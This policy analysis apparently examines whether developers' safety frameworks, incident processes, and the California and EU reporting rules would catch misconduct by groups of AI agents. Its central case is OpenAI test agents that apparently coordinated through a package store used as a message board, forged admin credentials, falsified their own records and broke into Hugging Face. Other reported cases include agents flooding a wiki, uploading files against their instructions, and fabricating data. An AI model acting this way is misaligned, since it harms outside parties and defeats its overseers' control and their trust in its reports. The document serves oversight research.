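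OpenAI says Astra took no part in the Hugging Face attack, but its technical report describes a separate incident on 19 July. Agents running on another unreleased model from Astra's family regained administrator access to Artifactory by using keys and code that earlier agents had left behind. The two models had different later training, so the incident does not show that Astra was already Critical in July. But it shows that agents can build on the work of agents that ran on a different model and have since stopped, which a rating for either model alone would not capture.

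OpenAI did much of what a Critical rating would have required for the research model. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the model. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on its latest models for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. A Critical rating before the test might have prevented the attack, since it would have required stronger safeguards during development. After the attack, the rating mattered less to OpenAI's response than to whether the company had kept its promises.

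OpenAI's new test for this kind of misconduct also covers only one model at a time. The model is given the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with tempting targets planted nearby. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, because an agent that never looks for a way to cheat is less likely to find a message board for cheats. But some of the July agents hesitated until another agent told them to go ahead, and a test without other agents can't measure that influence.

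### Gaps by design and gaps by omission

Developers have a strong defence against criticism that their frameworks missed these episodes. Anthropic says its policy "is not designed to be comprehensive" and should stay focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, leaving other harms to its usage policy and research. OpenAI says it set a high bar for what its framework covers so that the most severe risks would get enough attention, and that its other safety work covers many less severe ones.

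This reasoning has some merit. Triggers are useful because they force a company to do something expensive, and a company that had to do so over every odd event would soon weaken them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which major developers' agents faked results, escaped from tests or did things their users did not want. If each had required a two-week pause like OpenAI's, the pauses would add up to 88 weeks across those companies, and an episode like the crustacean religion does not justify even one.

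OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion from the risks it tracks is open to disagreement, but it was deliberate. OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions.

It gave no such explanation for leaving out groups of agents. In its technical report, it describes the agents' coordination as "unexpected" and says that its network controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time. The omission sounds much more like an oversight. Anthropic's case is less clear, because its wording could cover groups and it has since run experiments on them.

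So the developers set the severity lines deliberately, but their focus on single models looks at least partly like an omission. If OpenAI's levels referred to "a model, or any number of copies working together", the Hugging Face attack would have a much stronger case for being rated Critical, but Moltbook, the Morse code transfer and the all-night conversations would still not be severe enough. If the developers instead kept their focus on single models but lowered the severity line to $100,000, the Morse code loss would be large enough, but xAI would still have no dangerous ability to measure.

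A developer that wanted to close the most important gap would therefore start with groups of its own agents. This would add few false alarms, because nobody would have to react to forum posts. It would also fit Goemans and colleagues' proposal to supplement model-level rules rather than replace them.

### Small episodes as warnings

Critics of the high severity lines can reply that a small episode may be an early sign of a large one, and the Hugging Face case supports them. The agents' first note, in May, harmed nobody. Two weeks later, agents were using a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly with information from one another's notes. They broke into Hugging Face 60 days after the first note.

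None of the earlier steps caused harm close to 50 deaths or $1 billion, so a framework triggered only by harm on that scale would not have registered any of them. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

But we know about these signals because of what happened afterwards. Moltbook ran for more than eight months and led to nothing comparable. The conversations at Anthropic's shop ended once staff wrote firmer prompts. A developer that treated every strange exchange between agents as the start of a cyberattack would nearly always be wrong.

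The break-in killed no one, and neither company has reported losses near $1 billion, so even this episode was not a catastrophe. That does not excuse OpenAI's framework, because the break-in was exactly the kind of event OpenAI had said it feared. The company had written that it was concerned about models that could bypass a sandbox because such models could stop it from noticing other dangers.

The warnings that mattered also came from inside OpenAI. Someone who read the notes in Artifactory might have predicted the July attack on Hugging Face, but someone who studied Moltbook closely in February could not have predicted it from that. The argument that small episodes warn of large ones is therefore strongest for a developer's own agents, where the same models, tools and incentives are still in place the next day, and it gives developers much less reason to watch other people's forums.

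On 27 June, OpenAI's staff knew that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, and let the test continue. If the company's framework had required staff to pause any test in which agents set up their own communication channel, they would have had to pause this one two weeks before the break-in. Such a rule could be based on the agents' conduct alone, without any estimate of deaths or financial losses.

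OpenAI has since adopted something similar. It says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that its monitors now alert staff to a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it checks, which suggests how much computing power a lower threshold can require. OpenAI also plans to include these safeguards in the revised Preparedness Framework.

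The announcement does not mention groups of agents, though some of the changes will affect them. For example, OpenAI is removing vulnerable services that its agents share, which leaves the agents fewer ways to interact. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, deals in turn with the research, internal use and public release stages of a model.

The new rule should catch agents that break out of a sandbox, but it is less certain to catch them at the beginning. The agents that built the first message board in May used a login OpenAI had given them, on a service they had permission to use, and did not exploit any flaw. One of them left a note asking the others for a file.

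## Whether any incident process would have recorded the episodes

When an agent left that first note in May, no trigger covered it and no test counted such notes. An incident process had the best chance of catching the message board early, because it can start from anything odd that somebody notices. OpenAI staff noticed the board twice before the break-in at Hugging Face.

Even after someone notices an event, the process can fail at two later stages. Someone has to record it as a group event, which means writing down that agents were influencing one another and not just that a server was behaving strangely. Then someone has to decide whether to tell anyone outside the company.

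### From detection to outside report

OpenAI describes its AI Safety Incident Response Plan in its Frontier Governance Framework. The plan works roughly like this:

1. **Detection.** A possible incident comes to light through automated monitoring, staff, users, regulators or the press. Users can send support tickets, and there are forms for reports from outside.
2. **Triage.** Staff decide whether the event counts as an AI safety incident, grade its severity and alert the relevant teams.
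3. **Investigation.** A response team looks for the root cause, scope and impact, and contains the problem if necessary.
4. **Repair.** The company works on longer-term fixes and may hold a retrospective.
5. **Outside reporting.** Staff check whether a law requires a report, and whether OpenAI should tell anyone else.

Someone worried about Moltbook could have started this process by filling in a form. OpenAI says the plan has a broad scope, and OpenAI staff also review activity on other companies' platforms. But the published description contains no severity grades or deadlines, so it is hard to predict what would have happened to the form at step 2.

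OpenAI has a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents. An agent that breaks into a server could fall under either plan, and the choice probably affects which experts look at it.

California's Senate Bill 53 requires other large developers to explain in their frameworks how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. In December 2025, Anthropic published a compliance framework for that law, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, that covers its response to safety incidents. In its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025, Google DeepMind says it aims to inform governments if a model reaches a capability level that poses a serious unmitigated risk to the public. That commitment depends on the model's capability, so misconduct by a group of less capable agents would not trigger it.

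OpenAI's process is the most useful one to examine, because its own account shows where the process broke down.

### Why the early sightings went nowhere

A team saw the message board in late May, but the information did not reach the leaders who handled the outage in July.

The second sighting was more detailed. A port sweep, in which a program checks a network for open entrances, triggered the alert on 27 June. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym, the hacking test, and found that its agents were using the package store to reach other parts of the network as well as to leave messages. This was the closest anyone came to recording a group event before the break-in, but the on-call staff let the test continue.

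Their explanation may have sounded reassuring. ExploitGym tests how well agents can hack, so hacking by its agents could look like a sign that the test was working.

By 5 July the same activity looked like an ordinary security problem. Responders found an unauthorised user account, plug-ins that could run commands, and other signs that someone had gained administrator control of Artifactory. They took the software offline and revoked the agents' credentials. The next day, five days before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI told JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory, about the flaw, so JFrog heard of the episode as a bug report.

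Employees had also raised a more general concern. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* story about two employees who emailed top executives because they were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

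OpenAI's policy is that staff should raise safety concerns that colleagues are not addressing, so these employees did what the company wanted. OpenAI also cautions in the policy that disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong. That is fair advice for most arguments at work, but a warning about missing monitoring is easy to treat as just a disagreement, because without the monitoring there may be no incident to point to.

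Their emails were not about the message board, so acting on them would not have recorded the episode directly, but it might have led OpenAI to run its chain-of-thought monitor on the July tests.

OpenAI's two accounts of 26 August differ slightly on how much blame the company accepts. The technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while OpenAI's summary says they "should have". "Should have" is right for 27 June at least, because by then the responders had found both the message board and the route into the network.

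### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. Staff now have 30 minutes from notification to rule out a false alarm, so a severe case should stop within about an hour of detection.

Judging by the log of the Hugging Face attack, a pause that took an hour would have been too late to stop the company's credentials spreading but would have prevented most of the damage, provided that staff paused the whole group and not just the agent that set off the alert. An agent first got a Hugging Face server to disclose confidential settings at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, and the company's credentials were on the message board 26 minutes later. The agents did not run their first command on a Hugging Face server until 16:07, more than 11 hours after the first disclosure. OpenAI is building tools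 that can halt every run of a particular test or type of agent at once.

The rule also means that staff who are unsure now need a reason to let the test continue, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop it. This is an improvement, but it might not have changed the decision on 27 June, because the responders were sure where the port sweep came from. They had traced it to a known test, and someone in a hurry could treat that as proof of a false alarm.

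OpenAI is adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour to its incident plan, a less noticed reform that would do more to catch group behaviour. Staff would have to escalate events including "unauthorized cross-agent or cross-run coordination". The note from May fits that description, even though the agent that left it used a login OpenAI had given it. The protocol will also specify who can stop a run, who tells affected companies, and who can approve a restart.

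In August OpenAI was still working out the severity levels, so it is unclear how urgently staff would have to treat a note that only asks for a file. The company has since expanded its monitoring, which by 18 November covered most uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

### What California requires companies to report

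Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

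A developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law also requires the office to give the public a way to report incidents.

None of the recorded episodes is known to have injured anyone or come near the law's $1 billion threshold, so an episode could qualify under the law only through deception. The Hugging Face attack is the only serious candidate.

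The exception for evaluations probably does not cover the attack, even though it happened during one. ExploitGym was designed to test whether agents could exploit flaws in the programs it gave them, not whether they would deceive OpenAI.

It is less clear whether the agents deceived OpenAI. They forged administrator credentials, and some falsified parts of their own records. But a lawyer could argue that forging a credential deceives a computer rather than the developer, and the agents were open about their plans in their chains of thought. Still, OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot" about agents that can get around technical controls, so it would be awkward for the company to deny that the risk had increased.

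Reporting the incident would have been the cautious choice. If OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, when it connected its agents with Hugging Face, the deadline for reporting was 4 August. The company had told the public by then, so the legal duty to report would have added little. That duty would matter more for an incident that no victim had noticed.

### What the European code requires

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, as one that leads directly or indirectly to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, also covers serious cybersecurity breaches.

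The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains that the code gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The code also allows ten days for a death and two for disruption of critical infrastructure. The reports go to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, so the public might never see them.

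The attack on Hugging Face fits this definition much better than it fits California's, because a cybersecurity breach can be serious without injuring anyone. Five days from 20 July would have been 25 July.

A regulator could argue that an earlier deadline applied. On 5 July, OpenAI found that someone had taken administrator control of its package store, and its responders had already linked agents to that store in June. If this was a serious breach and OpenAI had enough information to know that its models were involved, the report was due on 10 July, the day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A regulator would have been very unlikely to stop the attack in one day, but whoever prepared the report would have had to ask what the agents were doing in the store.

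It is also debatable whether the law covers an internal test. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI never planned to release the research model that powered most of the attackers, but GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale. Read narrowly, the law might therefore cover only the smaller part of the group, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and not the agents running the research model, which did most of the hacking.

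OpenAI's framework has a similar limit, because its risk assessments mainly apply to models the company has released. They apply to internal models "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. The July attack fits that description well.

The Next Web reports that 15 US states demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence about the Hugging Face hack, and that California's attorney general is reportedly investigating it. In early September it was unclear whether the EU's AI Office was among the dozens of government agencies OpenAI said it was working with.

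### Harm spread over several companies' models

California and the EU both ask what a particular company's model did, which works poorly when the agents in a group run on different companies' models. Suppose agents running on three companies' models all call the same hospital to find earlier appointments for their owners. They tie up the phone lines, and a patient who cannot get through dies.

Under the European code, each company would have ten days to report the death once it knew that its model had contributed, even indirectly. The AI Office might receive three reports, each about a model that had made many phone calls, and someone there would have to connect them.

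In California there might be no report, because one death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe and it is hard to say that a company lost control of its model when every agent did what its owner wanted.

Both rules also depend on the companies finding out, and the hospital probably could not tell which model had made each call.

### The agents on a German wiki

A second OpenAI episode stayed private even after the company's leaders knew about it. The company's agents wrote thousands of posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports roughly 17,000 posts, and The Next Web reports roughly 18,000.

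Outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published their findings on 4 September. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks and kept it hidden while they dealt with Hugging Face. A spokesperson said the company's legal team had not discouraged an investigation.

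OpenAI explained that it had treated the wiki posts as an example of misalignment, similar to others it had already shared, whereas the Hugging Face break-in had gone through a standard security response. The distinction is reasonable, since Hugging Face had suffered a break-in and the wiki posts looked like a research finding. But it meant that OpenAI treated an event on somebody else's website as less urgent because nobody had broken into anything.

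OpenAI also said that the AI industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web points out that OpenAI had signed one, the EU's code, but agrees that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts does not clearly fit any of the code's categories.

### OpenAI's voluntary reports

On 16 September OpenAI introduced its own standard in OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe how it works. Any employee can flag a case, and safety and alignment teams then put it on one of three tracks:

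| Track | Time until OpenAI tells the public |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Six business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases involving other organisations | Longer, with no fixed deadline |

Employees who think a case should be public can appeal to senior leaders if they are overruled. OpenAI can publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but it can delay the details for legal or security reasons.

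The first six cases did not include the wiki, but two of them involved groups. One was the message board in Artifactory, which OpenAI had already described in August. In the other, agents working together uploaded a workbook to public file-sharing sites so that other agents could download it, although their instructions allowed only local files.

The remaining cases mostly concern a single model's conduct. In one, a model searched GitHub for other people's exposed access keys and then made up earnings data when it could not find what it needed. OpenAI says it observed all six behaviours within the previous six months, but according to Fried and Sabin the earliest happened in October. If both accounts are right, at least one behaviour went unnoticed for more than four months.

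The new deadlines could have made a difference in the spring. If an employee had flagged the message board on Friday 29 May and the deadlines had run from that day, OpenAI would have had to publish by 8 June on the fastest track, or by 16 June after a minor investigation. Both dates fall before 26 June, when agents gained administrator access to Artifactory.

However, the case might have followed the slowest disclosure track. On 26 May, agents had already used Hugging Face users' exposed credentials to create files on the company's site, which OpenAI says was unrelated to the July attack. The fixed deadlines may no longer apply once another company is involved. There can be good reasons for that, such as giving the other company time to fix a flaw, but the public could then wait longest to hear about the events that most affect outsiders.

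Fried and Sabin also quote Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, who says the company is acting voluntarily because the industry has no explicit disclosure standards. A voluntary process is useful, particularly for events that fall below every legal threshold, but OpenAI can change it at any time and it doesn't bind other developers.

### Who was responsible for Moltbook

Nobody had a clear duty to report the group behaviour on Moltbook. The posts, including those about a crustacean religion, injured no one and were not a cybersecurity breach. The exposed database may have created duties under privacy law, but those duties concern people's data rather than how agents influence one another.

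Asking who could have acted is more useful. Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute answer this question by sorting groups of agents into three tiers: those governed by one organisation, those under rules shared by several organisations, and those on the open internet.

Moltbook does not fit neatly into one tier, because its agents belonged to thousands of unconnected people, as on the open internet, but its operator could set rules for everyone. The study also assumes that an organisation governs at least one of the agents, and it does not directly analyse personal agents dealing only with one another. The study's general approach still works if you ask what each party could see and change.

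| Party | What it could see | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of the models | The public forum, and requests to models on their own servers | How a model behaves, and who can use it |
| The OpenClaw project | Its software, and problems that users reported | The default settings in new versions |
| Moltbook, owned by Meta from March | Every post and account | Posting limits, logins and what stays online |
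| The agents' owners | Their own agents' files and instructions | An agent's interests, schedule and access to passwords |

Which party should act depends on the problem. Moltbook was best placed to deal with February's wave of token posts because one posting limit would have applied to every agent, whereas Anthropic could have blocked only the agents that ran on Claude. A model's developer could do more about posts that tried to hijack any agent that read them, since a model that resists such tricks will resist them on every website. Owners were responsible for deciding whether to give their passwords to an agent that read strangers' posts.

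The OpenClaw project is the hardest to classify. It could discourage risky setups through its default settings, but people run the software on their own computers and often change the setup.

Meta's purchase of Moltbook removed one obstacle, because the company could now study both its own models and the forum where agents met. But Meta's February 2025 safety framework focused on whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe, and owning the forum does not affect whether a model meets that test.

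OpenAI could also register Moltbook when it reviews its framework, which it does at least once a year. Incidents elsewhere in the industry are among the things it may consider. This review seems better suited to Moltbook than a response team that has to decide what to do by the end of the day. A reviewer could ask whether a similar forum would be dangerous with more capable agents, without pretending that the original was an emergency.

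### Chats, payments and a government test

The all-night conversations at Anthropic's shop went through all three stages without any formal process. Staff noticed them and dealt with them as a problem between two agents, and the company later described them publicly. No law required this, and a formal investigation would have wasted time.

Evan Ratliff's agents were different because the company that made their model was not there to observe them. It would have learned of their exchange only if an employee heard his podcast or Ratliff reported it. He had little reason to report it, since he had lost $30 and could fix the problem himself.

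xAI was more likely to learn of the transfer of tokens from Grok's wallet, because it happened in public on X, which Elon Musk also owns. The laws described here probably did not require anyone to report it. California's definition does not fit, because Grok was translating a message, not deceiving xAI. A European regulator could ask whether the loss was serious harm to property, but most of the money was reportedly returned. The most useful report would have gone to Bankr, which could restore the protection it had removed.

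In the British government's test, the UK AI Security Institute caught the misconduct and reported it. An outside tester is a valuable channel because it can recognise agents' misconduct and has no product to launch. Hugging Face lacked that advantage. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the company went to the local police before it knew that the attackers were OpenAI's agents.

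### Public incident databases

Two public databases contain some of the episodes. The AI Incident Database lists the Morse code transfer as Incident 1556, and its account shows that the loss required both Grok and Bankrbot. It also has an entry for the cryptocurrency agent aixbt, though that was probably a break-in involving only one agent.

The OECD's monitor has an entry for the tokens that Grok named in March 2025. The entry includes the group behaviour, but its AI-written summary wrongly describes Grok as the creator of a wallet that Bankrbot had opened.

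OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) mentions the Hugging Face attack only as background. The entry is about OpenAI's decision in August to dissolve its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and give the work to other groups. This reorganisation is relevant to whether OpenAI will handle the next warning better, but it isn't agent behaviour, so counting entries like this one would be a bad way to estimate how often groups of agents misbehave.

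The summary, again written by AI, refers to "rogue AI agents" that hacked Hugging Face. It does not mention the message board.
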